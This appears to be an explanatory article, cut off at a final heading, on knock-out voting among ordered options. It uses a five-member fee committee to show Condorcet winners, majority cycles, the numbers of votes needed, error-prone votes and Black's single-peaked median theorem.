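# Knock-out voting among ordered options and its limits

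## What is a knock-out vote among ordered options?

In a knock-out vote, a group chooses one option from several by voting on two at a time. The option with fewer votes drops out, the winner faces another, and the last one left is the group's choice. Many legislatures do something close to this when they vote on an amendment first and on the bill afterwards. The options often have a natural order from low to high because they are points on a scale, such as tax rates, budgets, closing dates or speed limits.

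Condorcet and Borda, two eighteenth-century French scholars, worked out much of the theory behind such votes, but later writers lost sight of their work. The same happened to the work of Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, who returned to these problems in 1884. The economist Duncan Black arrived at the ideas again in the 1940s. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, quotes the verdict that Black is the true founder of the field because his work was not forgotten.

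Voting on pairs makes sense because simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions, as Kenneth May proved in 1952. Miller (1988) lists these conditions in *Voting*: there is always a result, even if it is a tie; it doesn't matter who cast which vote; the rule treats both options equally; and when the two are tied, one change of vote in an option's favour makes it the winner. With three or more options, majority rule can be extended in many ways, which can produce different winners. Miller gives an example with nineteen voters and four options in which each option wins under some ordinary voting method.

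### A committee sets a fee

Suppose a committee of five has to set a fee, and the possible values are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Members A to E rank them like this:

| Member | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Each fee is the favourite of exactly one member, so a vote for favourites would end in a tie. The committee instead votes between the two lowest fees, then between the winner and the next lowest fee, and so on up to the highest.

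| Vote | For the lower fee | For the higher fee | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 10 | A | B, C, D, E | 10 |
| 10 against 20 | A, B | C, D, E | 20 |
| 20 against 30 | A, B, C | D, E | 20 |
| 20 against 40 | A, B, C | D, E | 20 |

The fee is 20. C was on the winning side in all four votes. D and E voted with C to defeat 10, and A and B voted with C to defeat 30 and 40.

### Majority preference, Condorcet winners and cycles

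Each line of that table is a pairwise majority vote, a vote between two options in which the one with more support wins. If more voters rank X above Y than Y above X, X is majority-preferred to Y, or beats it. The committee voted on only four pairs, but the members' rankings determine the result for all ten. In the next table, each number is how many members prefer the fee on the left to the fee at the top, so the fee on the left wins if the number is 3 or more.

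| | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |

The row for 20 has a win in every column. An option that beats every other option is called the Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, because two such options would each have to beat the other.

A Condorcet winner may be the first choice of few voters, or of none if there are four or more options. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) distinguishes it from a majority winner, which more than half the voters rank first. A majority winner beats every other option with the same supporters, whereas a Condorcet winner may need a different majority against each one. In the committee, only one of the five members ranks 20 first, and 20 wins through two different majorities.

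The table also gives a complete majority ranking of 20, 30, 10, 40 and 0, in which each fee beats all those below it. This happens to be C's own ranking. The majority preference here is transitive, meaning that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. Voting theory normally assumes that each voter's preferences are transitive, but majority preferences may not be. Suppose one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a cycle, and it has no Condorcet winner, because whichever option the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other option.

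### The scale, the agenda and the word "tournament"

The fee committee voted on the fees in order of size, but it could have used any order. The scale order is the order of the fees from low to high, and the agenda is the order in which the chair puts them to the vote. Suppose the agenda is instead 40, 0, 30, 10, 20. Then 40 beats 0 by 3 to 2, 30 beats 40 by 4 to 1, 30 beats 10 by 3 to 2, and 20 beats 30 by 3 to 2. The committee still chooses 20, because 20 beats every other option, so none can knock it out.

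A parliament need not vote on proposals in the order they fall on a scale. For example, it could take them in the reverse of the order in which members proposed them, starting with the last amendment and ending with a vote between the bill, as amended, and the status quo.

Voting theorists use "tournament" to mean the full record of which option beats which, whereas in everyday speech it usually means a cup competition with eliminations. Miller defines it as a diagram with a point for each option and an arrow between every two points, running from the winner to the loser. The name comes from the round robin, in which every contestant plays every other once and no game ends in a draw. The table of ten comparisons above therefore contains the committee's tournament, while the four votes that the members actually held are a knock-out. Some writers draw the arrows from loser to winner instead.

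### Three ways to run the votes

In the sequential knock-out used in the fee example, two options go to a vote, the winner meets the next on the agenda, and so on until every option has entered. Miller traces one of its older names, "ordinary committee procedure", to Black. Parliaments and most of the later literature call it the amendment procedure. Black's 1948 article starts instead from a round robin. As Vlek summarises it, the committee puts every motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that can get a simple majority over each of the rest. Where majority preference is transitive, a committee can skip many of those votes.

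In a legislature, each vote in a sequential knock-out is in effect a choice between two options, although members vote yes or no. Suppose there is no fee at present, a bill would introduce a fee of 30, and an amendment would change it to 20. The vote on the amendment is then a choice between a bill with a fee of 20 and a bill with a fee of 30. In the committee above, the amendment passes by 3 to 2. The vote on the amended bill is a choice between 20 and the present fee of 0, and the bill also passes by 3 to 2. Only options on the agenda can win, so 10 and 40 cannot, because nobody proposed them.

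A bracket works like a sports cup. The options meet in pairs, the winners go through to the next round, and each round halves the field. With five options, one pair has to meet in a preliminary vote. If 0 meets 10 there, 10 goes through and the semi-finals are 10 against 20 and 30 against 40. Option 20 beats 10 by 3 to 2, option 30 beats 40 by 4 to 1, and 20 wins the final by 3 to 2. The sequential knock-out and the bracket both consist entirely of votes between two single options, but they differ in how many votes an option may have to win. In the sequential version, 0 and 10 would each need four wins, while 40, which enters last, would need one.

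In the successive procedure, the chair puts options to the vote one at a time instead of in pairs. If a majority accepts an option, it wins and the voting stops. If a majority rejects it, the next option comes up, and if all but one have been rejected, the last one wins by default. Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu (2012) explain in *A Foundation for Strategic Agenda Voting* that with three options a, b and c in that order, voters first choose between a and the prospect of a later choice from b and c.

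Comparing one option with a set is harder than comparing two options, and a voter could reasonably do it in more than one way. The simplest convention is that a voter says yes only to the best of the options still available. If the fees are then voted on in scale order, 0 gets one yes, from A, and fails. Next, 10 gets two, from A and B, and also fails. A, B and C then all accept 20 because the cheaper fees are gone, and the voting ends without a separate vote on 30 or 40.

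If the committee votes on 20 first and leaves the others in order, only C says yes, because each of the other members still hopes to get a favourite. After 20 is rejected, 0 fails with one yes and 10 with two, and the committee accepts 30 over 40 by 4 to 1. Three of the five members like 30 less than 20. This is the main difference between the methods, since the sequential knock-out is the only procedure Miller compares in the 1988 article that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

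### Which parliaments use which

The successive procedure is nonetheless the more common of the two in Europe. Apesteguia and colleagues sort legislatures by procedure, relying on a survey that the political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch published in 2000:

| Procedure | Legislatures |
|---|---|
| Sequential knock-out (amendment procedure) | Canada, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
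| Successive procedure | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, European Parliament |

The literature sometimes calls the two procedures "Anglo-American" and "Euro-Latin". The labels fit only roughly, since Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the "Anglo-American" procedure and Ireland uses the "Euro-Latin" one. The table does not describe every vote. It omits brackets, and Miller warns that the textbook knock-out only approximates what English-speaking parliaments do.

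### Working assumptions

To simplify the arithmetic, Miller assumes that the number of voters is odd, that every voter ranks the options without ties, and that nobody abstains. These assumptions rule out tied votes. They also remove the difference between a simple majority, which is more votes than the other side, and an absolute majority, which is more than half of the whole membership.

Miller considers little to be lost by leaving out ties, because they are rare in a large electorate and small bodies usually have a rule for breaking them. But if the existing state of affairs wins every tie, it has a head start over any proposal, and if the chair has a casting vote, one member counts for more than the rest. Drawing lots avoids both problems but leaves policy to luck. Sweden drew lots in the 1970s, when government and opposition held 175 seats each, and then cut its parliament from 350 seats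 to 349. Ties could also arise in the fee committee, where 20 would tie 2 to 2 with every other fee on the list if C stayed at home.

The last assumption, which holds until the discussion reaches strategy, is that voters are sincere, meaning that at each step they vote for whichever option, or set of options, they like better. Black's 1948 article also assumes that members vote in accordance with their own valuation of the motions. In a vote between 20 and 30, a sincere D votes for 30 because D prefers it, without considering which of the two would be easier for 40 to beat in the final vote.

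## Why does a knock-out find the majority-preferred option, and how many votes does it take?

When members vote sincerely and there are no ties, each vote between two options goes to the one that a majority prefers. Suppose one option, W, is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others. W then wins every vote it enters, wherever it first appears on the agenda. An option can leave a knock-out only by losing, so W is the final winner.

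The proof does not depend on when W enters or which options it meets, so it holds for a sequential knock-out in any order and for a bracket with any pairings. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, cover both cases by drawing the agenda as a tree, with one option at the tip of each branch. Where two branches join, the surviving options face each other in a vote, and the winner moves on towards the root. A sequential knock-out is a lopsided tree and a bracket is a balanced one, but in both W wins every vote on its path to the root.

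Pini and colleagues define a Condorcet winner as an option that wins under every agenda. This is equivalent to beating every other option head-to-head. If X loses to some option Y, the chair can start the voting with X against Y, which eliminates X immediately.

The proof applies only when every vote is between two single options, so it does not cover the successive procedure, under which the fee committee could reject 20.

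### Transitivity is enough, but not necessary

If majority preference is transitive, there is always a Condorcet winner, and a knock-out finds it. Each losing option was beaten by one that either won the knock-out or lost later to another option, and so on up to the final winner. By transitivity, a majority therefore prefers the final winner to every other option. The fee committee never voted on 20 against 0, but 20 beat 10 and 10 beat 0, so if majority preference is transitive, a majority must also prefer 20 to 0.

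A Condorcet winner can also exist without transitivity. Miller gives an example with three voters and four options:

| Voter | Best | 2nd | 3rd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | v | y | z |
| 2 | y | v | z | x |
| 3 | z | v | x | y |

Nobody ranks v first, yet v beats x with the votes of voters 2 and 3, y with those of 1 and 3, and z with those of 1 and 2. The other three options form a cycle: x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. The knock-out still selects v, because v beats whichever of the three it meets. Transitivity is a condition on all the comparisons, but a Condorcet winner only has to win its own. With 16 options, that is 15 comparisons out of 120.

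The cycle does affect which option comes second. The last vote is between z and v if the agenda is x, y, z, v, between x and v if it is y, z, x, v, and between y and v if it is z, x, y, v. A knock-out finds the majority-preferred option without ranking the rest, even when majority preference is transitive. In the fee committee's last vote, 20 defeated 40, which is fourth in the majority ranking of the five fees.

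### How many votes a knock-out takes

Each vote removes one option, so a knock-out among m options takes m − 1 votes, however the bracket is arranged. No method that always picks the Condorcet winner can guarantee fewer votes. Hulett (2019), in *Single-Elimination Brackets Fail to Approximate Copeland Winner*, explains that every option except the chosen one must lose at least once, because an option that has not lost could still beat all the others. Each vote produces only one loser, so producing m − 1 losers takes m − 1 votes.

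This minimum applies when the group knows nothing in advance about how the results of different votes are related. When the options lie on a scale, one vote between neighbouring values can sometimes rule out everything to one side of them, so the group can find the winner in fewer votes by repeatedly halving the range.

In a round robin, each of the m options meets the other m − 1, and each vote involves two options, so there are m(m − 1)/2 votes. For 16 options, this means 120 votes, compared with 15 in a knock-out.

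### What the votes leave open

The round robin's extra votes provide information that a knock-out does not. The winner of a sequential knock-out has beaten the survivor of the earlier votes and every option that entered after it, but it has not faced any option eliminated before it entered. As Miller points out, the votes therefore show that an option is a Condorcet winner only if it took part in the first vote.

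The fee committee's winner, 20, entered at the second vote, after 0 had been eliminated, so the two never met. The four results alone do not rule out that 0 would beat 20, which would put 0, 10 and 20 in a cycle. If the agenda had been 40, 0, 30, 10, 20, then 20 would have met only 30. In a bracket with four or more options, the winner never meets all the others.

The group cannot detect a cycle from the votes either. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and the chair starts with x against y. Option y drops out, so the group never finds out that y would have beaten z.

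The winner of a 16-option bracket has beaten four options, but Hulett shows that it might lose to all of the other eleven, even though another option would beat 14 of its 15 rivals. This is possible only if there is no Condorcet winner, and the group cannot tell from the bracket's 15 votes whether there is one.

### The cost of checking the winner

After a knock-out, every option except the winner has lost at least once, so only the winner can be the Condorcet winner. To check whether it is, the group can hold a vote between the winner and each option it has not yet met. If it wins all these votes, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses one, there is no Condorcet winner and the group can stop.

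The number of extra votes depends on how many options the winner has already beaten. In a bracket of 16, this is four, one for each round, which leaves 11 of its 15 rivals to check. The total is 15 + 11 = 26 votes. In general, if m is a power of two, the winner of a bracket has beaten log₂ m rivals (the number of times m can be halved before reaching 1), so the total is

(m − 1) + (m − 1 − log₂ m) = 2m − log₂ m − 2.

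For other values of m, we round the logarithm down because some options skip the preliminary round. With five fees, the formula gives 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. In the bracket from the previous section, 20 beat 10 and 30, so after the original four votes the committee would need only two more, 20 against 0 and 20 against 40.

| Options | Knock-out | Bracket plus check | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
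| 8 | 7 | 11 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 26 | 120 |
| 64 | 63 | 120 | 2,016 |

No other method can guarantee an answer in fewer votes. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, attributes the proof to Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan's *Finding Scores in Tournaments* (1997) and says that Procaccia rediscovered it in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (2008).

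We can see why by imagining an adversary who decides each result as the voting goes along and wants to prolong it. When two options that have not yet lost meet, the adversary gives the win to the one that has knocked out fewer others. An option that has not lost always beats one that has.

Under these rules, an option can knock out a second rival only if that rival has already knocked out at least one option, and a third only if the third has knocked out at least two. An option can therefore make k knock-outs only in a field of at least 2ᵏ options. In a field of 16, no option can knock out more than four others. The last unbeaten option has met at most four rivals in the 15 votes that knocked options out, so at least 11 more votes are needed to show that it beats the rest.

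Finding a winner and checking that it beats every other option can take fewer or more votes with a sequential knock-out than with a bracket. If the winner of a sequential knock-out among 16 options was in the first vote, it has already faced every other option, so 15 votes are enough. If it entered last, it has beaten one option and must still face 14, for a total of 29 votes. If a Condorcet winner is equally likely to be at any place on the agenda, the average is about 21.6 votes, compared with 26 for the bracket, although the bracket has the better worst case.

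These savings apply only to finding a Condorcet winner or showing that there is none. A group might instead want the options with the most pairwise wins, which exist even when no option beats all the others. Dey proves that any method for finding all of these must, in the worst case, compare every pair. *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* (Beretta, Nardini and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the option with the most wins loses to ℓ others, finding it takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to ℓ times m. The search therefore needs few comparisons when one option beats nearly all the rest.

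### When single votes go wrong

So far, we have assumed that every vote goes to the option the majority prefers. In practice, members press the wrong button, misread a motion or miss a vote. If each vote independently goes to the wrong option with chance p, W wins the knock-out with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, because it has to win all k of its votes. Mistakes in other votes don't affect this chance, since they only change which options W meets.

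With 16 options and p = 0.05, the format and W's place in it make a large difference:

| Format | Votes W must win | Chance that W wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 4 | 0.81 |
| Sequential, W enters first or second | 15 | 0.46 |
| Sequential, W enters ninth | 8 | 0.66 |
| Sequential, W enters last | 1 | 0.95 |

Only the last three places in the sequential knock-out are better for W than a place in the bracket. The average over all 16 places is 0.67, so the bracket is safer if the group has no idea which option is W. The last place is best for W, but it leaves the group with the least evidence that W beats every other option.

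Hulett cites earlier work which found that, under certain models of random results, no format with m − 1 votes or fewer gives the strongest competitor a better chance than a balanced bracket. That chance still shrinks as the number of options grows. With 1,024 options, W must win ten votes, and at p = 0.05 its chance of winning all ten is 0.60.

Using a single value of p is a simplification, because a mistaken vote is more likely to change a close result. Suppose each of the five members of the fee committee independently votes the wrong way 2 per cent of the time. A majority of 3 to 2 then loses about 5.7 per cent of the time, and a majority of 4 to 1 about 0.2 per cent. In this committee, the option 20 wins every comparison by only 3 to 2, so it has about a 5.7 per cent chance of losing each vote it enters.

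### Repeating votes

A group can reduce the risk by repeating votes. If it decides each contest by the best of three votes, and mistakes are independent, a 0.05 chance of error per contest falls to about 0.007. W's chance of winning the bracket of 16 rises from 0.81 to 0.97, and the group needs at most 45 votes instead of 15.

Repeats add the fewest votes in the late rounds. Making the final a best of five adds at most two votes and raises W's chance to nearly 0.98. Doing the same for all eight first-round contests raises W's chance by the same amount but can add 16 votes.

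Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) build an algorithm on this idea in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*. It pairs options at random in a bracket, and each pair meets repeatedly until one option is clearly ahead or the pair reaches a limit on meetings. Each round has half as many pairs as the last, while the limit for each pair grows by a factor of about 1.6, plus a small allowance for greater confidence. The number of meetings therefore shrinks each round, and the total stays proportional to the number of options.

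The algorithm may not return the best option, but the option it returns would beat the best one with probability at least ½ − ε. This guarantee fails with probability at most δ. The algorithm needs on the order of (m/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons, which Falahatgar and colleagues show is the best possible up to a constant factor. An earlier algorithm needed more comparisons, by a factor that grew with log m.

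If every comparison goes wrong with the same chance p, there is a definite minimum. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) contains a proof that any method with a risk of failure of at most δ needs at least

(m − 1) · ln(1/4δ) / D comparisons, where D = (1 − 2p) · ln((1 − p)/p).

For 16 options and p = 0.05, D is about 2.65. A risk of 1 in 100 takes at least 19 comparisons and a risk of 1 in 1,000 at least 32, so each tenfold cut in the risk raises the minimum by about 13. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) presents a method that finds the best option with a fixed risk of one in three, using a number of comparisons at most proportional to m, so a larger field need not mean a larger risk if the group is willing to repeat comparisons.

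### Asking a sample of voters

The same theory applies to opinion polls. If 60 per cent of a large electorate prefers X to Y, a voter drawn at random will name X with chance 0.6, so each answer is a comparison that goes wrong with chance 0.4. The chance of error now differs from pair to pair, and the number of comparisons needed depends on what the sampler can assume about the pattern. Falahatgar and colleagues report that, without any restriction on the chances, finding the best option takes a number of comparisons proportional to m².

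Their own algorithm relies on two restrictions on the options' leads. An option's lead over another is its chance of winning a comparison between them minus ½. If i ranks above j and j above k, the lead of i over k must be at least as large as each of the leads of i over j and j over k, and no larger than their sum.

Ordinary preferences on a scale can break both rules. In the fee committee, 30 beats 40 by 4 to 1, but 20, which ranks above 30, beats 40 by only 3 to 2, so its lead is too small. Also, 10 beats 40 and 40 beats 0, each by 3 to 2 (a lead of 0.1), but 10 beats 0 by 4 to 1 (a lead of 0.3), which is too large. The guarantee therefore does not cover a poll of voters like these, although their majority preference is transitive.

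*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that a Condorcet winner W exists. A sampler can then identify W by showing either that W beats every other option or that every other option loses to at least one option.

Suppose W leads Y by only 51 to 49, while a third option, Z, leads Y by 70 to 30. The number of answers needed to settle a pair grows with the inverse square of the lead. Confirming that W beats Y takes roughly 10,000 answers, times a factor that depends on the required confidence. Confirming that Z beats Y takes about 25, times the same factor, and is enough to rule Y out.

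The sampler must first find a strong opponent such as Z, which also takes votes. If many options beat Y clearly, a few trials will find one, but if only one does, the sampler may have to try most of the options. Saad and colleagues give an algorithm that strikes the best balance between searching and confirming without knowing the leads in advance, and they prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. When W has a close rival, the algorithm can need far fewer votes than methods that rely only on W's own comparisons.

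All these methods need fresh, independent answers. If members misunderstand a motion the same way each time, repeating the vote repeats the mistake. Beretta and colleagues describe research on persistent errors, where asking again always gives the same answer. Even the best ranking methods can then guarantee only that their first-placed option is near the top of the true order, within a number of places that grows with the logarithm of m.

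## When does a scale of options guarantee a majority-preferred one?

A knock-out finds the Condorcet winner if there is one, but some groups have none. When the options lie on a scale, a simple condition on the voters' preferences guarantees one. Duncan Black published this condition in 1948, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at it independently in 1951. Elkind, Lackner and Peters survey it and its later variants in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022).

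Black's condition is that every voter's preferences are single-peaked. Each voter has one best point on the scale, the peak, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Someone whose ideal income tax rate is 20 per cent should therefore prefer 40 per cent to 70. The condition does not restrict how a voter compares an option above the peak with one below it. For example, in the fee committee, B's peak is 10 and B ranks 0 above 20, while C's peak is 20 and C ranks 30 above 10. All five members have single-peaked preferences.

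An equivalent test is that, among any three options, a voter never likes the middle one least. So only the two ends of the scale can come last in a voter's ranking. Once we remove the last option, the next-to-last must be an end of what remains, and so on. With m options, this leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ possible rankings, which is 16 out of 120 for five options and 512 out of more than 3.6 million for ten.

### Black's theorem

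Black proved that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, the median voter's peak beats every other option. The median voter is the one in the middle when the voters are ordered by their peaks.

To see why, let n be the number of voters and c the median voter's peak. The median voter prefers c to any lower option. So does everyone further up the line, because c is either their own peak or lies between the lower option and their peak. Together they are at least (n + 1)/2 voters, a majority. Similarly, the median voter and everyone further down the line prefer c to any higher option, and they are also a majority.

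The peaks in the fee committee are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so C is the median voter and 20 wins. Only the order of the peaks matters, so if D wanted 4,000 instead of 40, the committee would still choose 20.

Majority preference is also transitive. If it were not, and there were no ties, some three options would form a cycle. But the voters' rankings of any three options are still single-peaked, because the middle one on the scale is nobody's least favourite. By Black's theorem, one of the three beats the other two, so they cannot form a cycle.

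We can find the whole majority ranking by repeating this step. Without 20, C's favourite is 30, and the peaks are 0, 10, 30, 30 and 40, so 30 comes second. Without 20 and 30, the peaks are 0, 10, 10, 40 and 40, so 10 comes third. Between 0 and 40, A and B prefer 0 and the others prefer 40, so 40 comes fourth. The full ranking is 20, 30, 10, 40, 0, which matches the table of ten comparisons.

This majority ranking is single-peaked, and Elkind and colleagues prove that it always is. So if the best option is missing from the agenda, the group's next choice is one of its neighbours on the scale. The theorem also holds for any selection of options and any odd number of voters who turn up. For example, if members proposed only 0, 30 and 40, then A and B would favour 0, C and E would favour 30, D would favour 40, and 30 would win.

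### Even numbers, ties and abstentions

If C stays at home, the peaks are 0, 10, 30 and 40, so there is no single middle peak. With an even number of voters, every option from the lower of the two middle peaks to the higher one is unbeaten. Here those options are 10, 20 and 30, which all tie. The fee of 0 loses to 10, and the fee of 40 loses to 30, each by 3 to 1.

Elkind and colleagues show that outright wins remain transitive in this case, but ties need not be. In the committee of four, 0 ties with 20 and 20 ties with 10, but 10 beats 0.

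The tie-breaking rule therefore matters. Suppose there is currently no fee, a tie keeps it that way, and a tie between two proposed fees goes to the higher one. Then 10 beats 0 on votes, 20 beats 10 on a tie, and 0 beats 20 on a tie. The tie-breaking rule produces a cycle even though all the preferences are single-peaked. If the members vote among the proposed fees first, then between the winner and no fee, 30 wins the first stage in any order. It then ties with 0, so there is no fee, even though three of the four members prefer a fee of 10 to none.

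A casting vote does not cause this problem if the chair's preferences are also single-peaked. It works like adding a voter with the same preferences as the chair, which makes the number of voters odd again. If B has the casting vote, the peaks are in effect 0, 10, 10, 30 and 40, and the committee chooses 10. If E has it, they are 0, 10, 30, 30 and 40, and the committee chooses 30.

Abstentions can leave a committee without a majority-preferred option even when it has an odd number of members. Black's theorem allows a voter to be indifferent between an option above the peak and one below it, but not between two on the same side. Elkind and colleagues reproduce an example by Peter Fishburn that shows why. In a version with fees of 0, 10 and 20, one of five members ranks them 10, 0, 20 from best to worst, and two rank them 20, 10, 0. The other two want no fee and don't care whether it is 10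 or 20, so they abstain between those two. Then 10 beats 0 by 3 to 2, 0 beats 20 by 3 to 2, and 20 beats 10 by 2 to 1. Members who oppose a proposal in any form can avoid creating such a cycle by still voting on its amendments.

### Other conditions that work

Single-peakedness is a condition on how voters see the options, while single-crossing is a condition on how the voters can be ordered. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for every two options, all those who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other. Tax rates are the standard example. If voters are lined up by income and one of them prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone with a lower income plausibly does too, because they gain more from what the tax pays for.

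With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is then the ranking of the voter in the middle of the line. Suppose this voter prefers X to Y. Everyone on at least one side of this voter must also prefer X, since otherwise preferences over the pair would cross twice. The middle voter and the voters on that side are a majority, so X beats Y.

The fee committee meets this condition if its members are ordered A, B, C, E, D. C is in the middle, so the majority ranking is the same as C's.

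Single-peaked preferences alone do not ensure this. Suppose E now thinks that any fee above 30 is outrageous and ranks the fees 30, 20, 10, 0, 40. E's preferences are still single-peaked, but A, B and E now prefer 0 to 40, so the majority ranking becomes 20, 30, 10, 0, 40, which no committee member has. Conversely, preferences can be single-crossing without being single-peaked on any scale.

The economist Amartya Sen found a broader condition, value restriction, in 1966. Among any three options, there must be one that no voter ranks best of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle option worst. So do the preferences of people who all want a polluting factory as far from their own homes as possible, because nobody ranks the middle of three sites along a road best.

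Value restriction prevents majority cycles. Suppose that majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one voter, so one voter must rank the options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Among these three voters, each option is ranked best once, second once and worst once, which value restriction rules out.

Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that no broader condition of this type is sufficient. If voters may choose their rankings from a list that includes those three, some group of voters will produce a cycle. But a particular group can include voters with all three rankings and still have a transitive majority preference, if other voters outweigh them.

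In 1982, Gabrielle Demange extended Black's condition from a line to a tree, a network with branches but no loops. For example, voters might be choosing a hospital site on a branching road, where each voter likes a site less the further it lies from their favourite along any route. With an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner. We can find it by holding a vote between each pair of neighbouring sites and moving from the loser to the winner. Since there are no loops, we must eventually reach a site that beats all its neighbours, and this is the Condorcet winner.

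This site, C, also beats those further away. If X is the next site on the way to a more distant site D, a majority prefers C to X. Everyone in that majority also prefers X to D, because no one ranks the middle of three sites along a route last. They therefore prefer C to D.

On a tree, however, the majority ranking of the options other than the Condorcet winner may contain a cycle. Miller's four-option example fits a tree with the Condorcet winner, v, at the centre and the three options that form a cycle at the ends of three branches. If nobody proposes v, there is no Condorcet winner among the other three, whereas on a line there is one whichever options are proposed.

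| Condition, with an odd number of voters | Always a Condorcet winner? | Majority preference always transitive? | Always a voter who holds the majority ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on a scale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single-crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value restriction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single-peaked on a tree | Yes | No | No |

### Finding the winner with fewer votes

If a group knows that its members' preferences are single-peaked on the scale, it can find the winner much faster than with a knock-out. In a vote between two neighbouring options, k and k + 1, everyone whose peak is at k or below prefers k, and everyone else prefers k + 1. If k wins, most peaks are at k or below, so the median peak is too, and the group can drop all the higher options at once.

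The quickest method is bisection, in which each vote is between the two neighbouring options in the middle of the remaining range. The fee committee would start with 20 against 30. When 20 wins, 30 and 40 drop out. The next vote is 10 against 20, which 20 wins, so the committee finishes after two votes instead of four. With a median peak of 0 or 10, it would have needed a third vote.

Bisection takes at most log₂ m votes, rounded up, to choose among m options. That is 4 votes for 16 options and 10 for 1,024, compared with 15 and 1,023 for a knock-out. No series of two-way votes can guarantee a result in fewer votes than bisection, because v votes have only 2ᵛ possible sequences of results, and each of the m options must be able to win.

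Bisection also takes fewer votes to guard against mistakes. With 16 options, four votes must go right in either bisection or a bracket, so the right option has the same chance of winning if each vote carries the same risk of error. Making every vote a best of three improves that chance equally in both, but it takes at most 12 votes with bisection and 45 in a bracket.

### One ballot, and no reason to lie

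An even shorter method, which takes one ballot, is to ask every member for their peak and choose the median. Members have no reason to misreport their peaks. A, whose peak is 0, cannot lower the result by naming a different fee, because A's peak is already below the median. Naming a fee above 20 would either leave the result the same or raise it, and A would like a higher fee less. The same reasoning applies in reverse to D and E, whose peaks are above the median, and C already gets the fee they most prefer.

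If the committee took the average instead, E could raise the fee from 20 to 22 by claiming a peak of 40.

In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied rules that treat all voters equally and never choose an option if everyone prefers some other one. He showed that such a rule never rewards misreporting on a fixed scale if and only if it takes the median of the n voters' peaks and n − 1 further values fixed in advance, known as phantom voters.

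A committee of five has four phantoms. With two at 0 and two at 40, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. With three at 0 and one at 40, the fee can reach a given level only if four of the five members, rather than three, have peaks at or above it.

Phantoms can also bring the result close to the average. Suppose the fee can be any amount from 0 to 40, three members want 0 and two want 40. The average is 16, and phantoms at 8, 16, 24 and 32 give exactly 16, although the majority prefers 0. A rule can therefore be safe from misreporting without selecting the Condorcet winner. The median has both properties when the phantoms are split equally between the two ends.

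A scale also reduces the number of comparisons needed to find a member's whole ranking. The member compares the two ends, puts the less preferred one last, and repeats this with the remaining options. C would answer four questions: 0 against 40, 10 against 40, 10 against 30 and 20 against 30. Without the scale, no method can guarantee a full ranking of five options in fewer than seven comparisons.

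### The price of the shortcut

These shortcuts can fail if preferences are not single-peaked on the scale that the group uses. Suppose there are five options, numbered 1 to 5 along the scale, and every voter ranks them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst. Bisection starts with 3 against 4. Everyone votes for 3, so 4 and 5 both drop out, although no one has voted on 5. Then 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 2, and the group ends up with 1. Any knock-out would have returned 5, everyone's favourite.

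Asking members for their peaks would have worked here, but it can also fail. Suppose three members rank three fees from best to worst, the first as 0, 40, 20, the second as 40, 0, 20, and the third as 20, 0, 40. The median peak is 20, which two of the three members like least. A knock-out would choose 0, which beats each of the others by 2 to 1.

A group can check the result of bisection as it would a knock-out, by putting the winner against every option it hasn't met. A winner that isn't at an end of the scale has already beaten both its neighbours. With 16 options, the total is then 4 + 13 = 17 votes, or 18 if the winner is at an end, compared with 26 for a bracket and its check. In the fee committee, winning two more votes, against 0 and 40, would prove that 20 is the Condorcet winner without assuming that preferences are single-peaked. That would make four votes in total. If the winner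 loses a check vote, and nobody has voted by mistake, then either preferences are not single-peaked or the result depends on ties, and the group has to use a slower method.

### How nearly single-peaked are real preferences?

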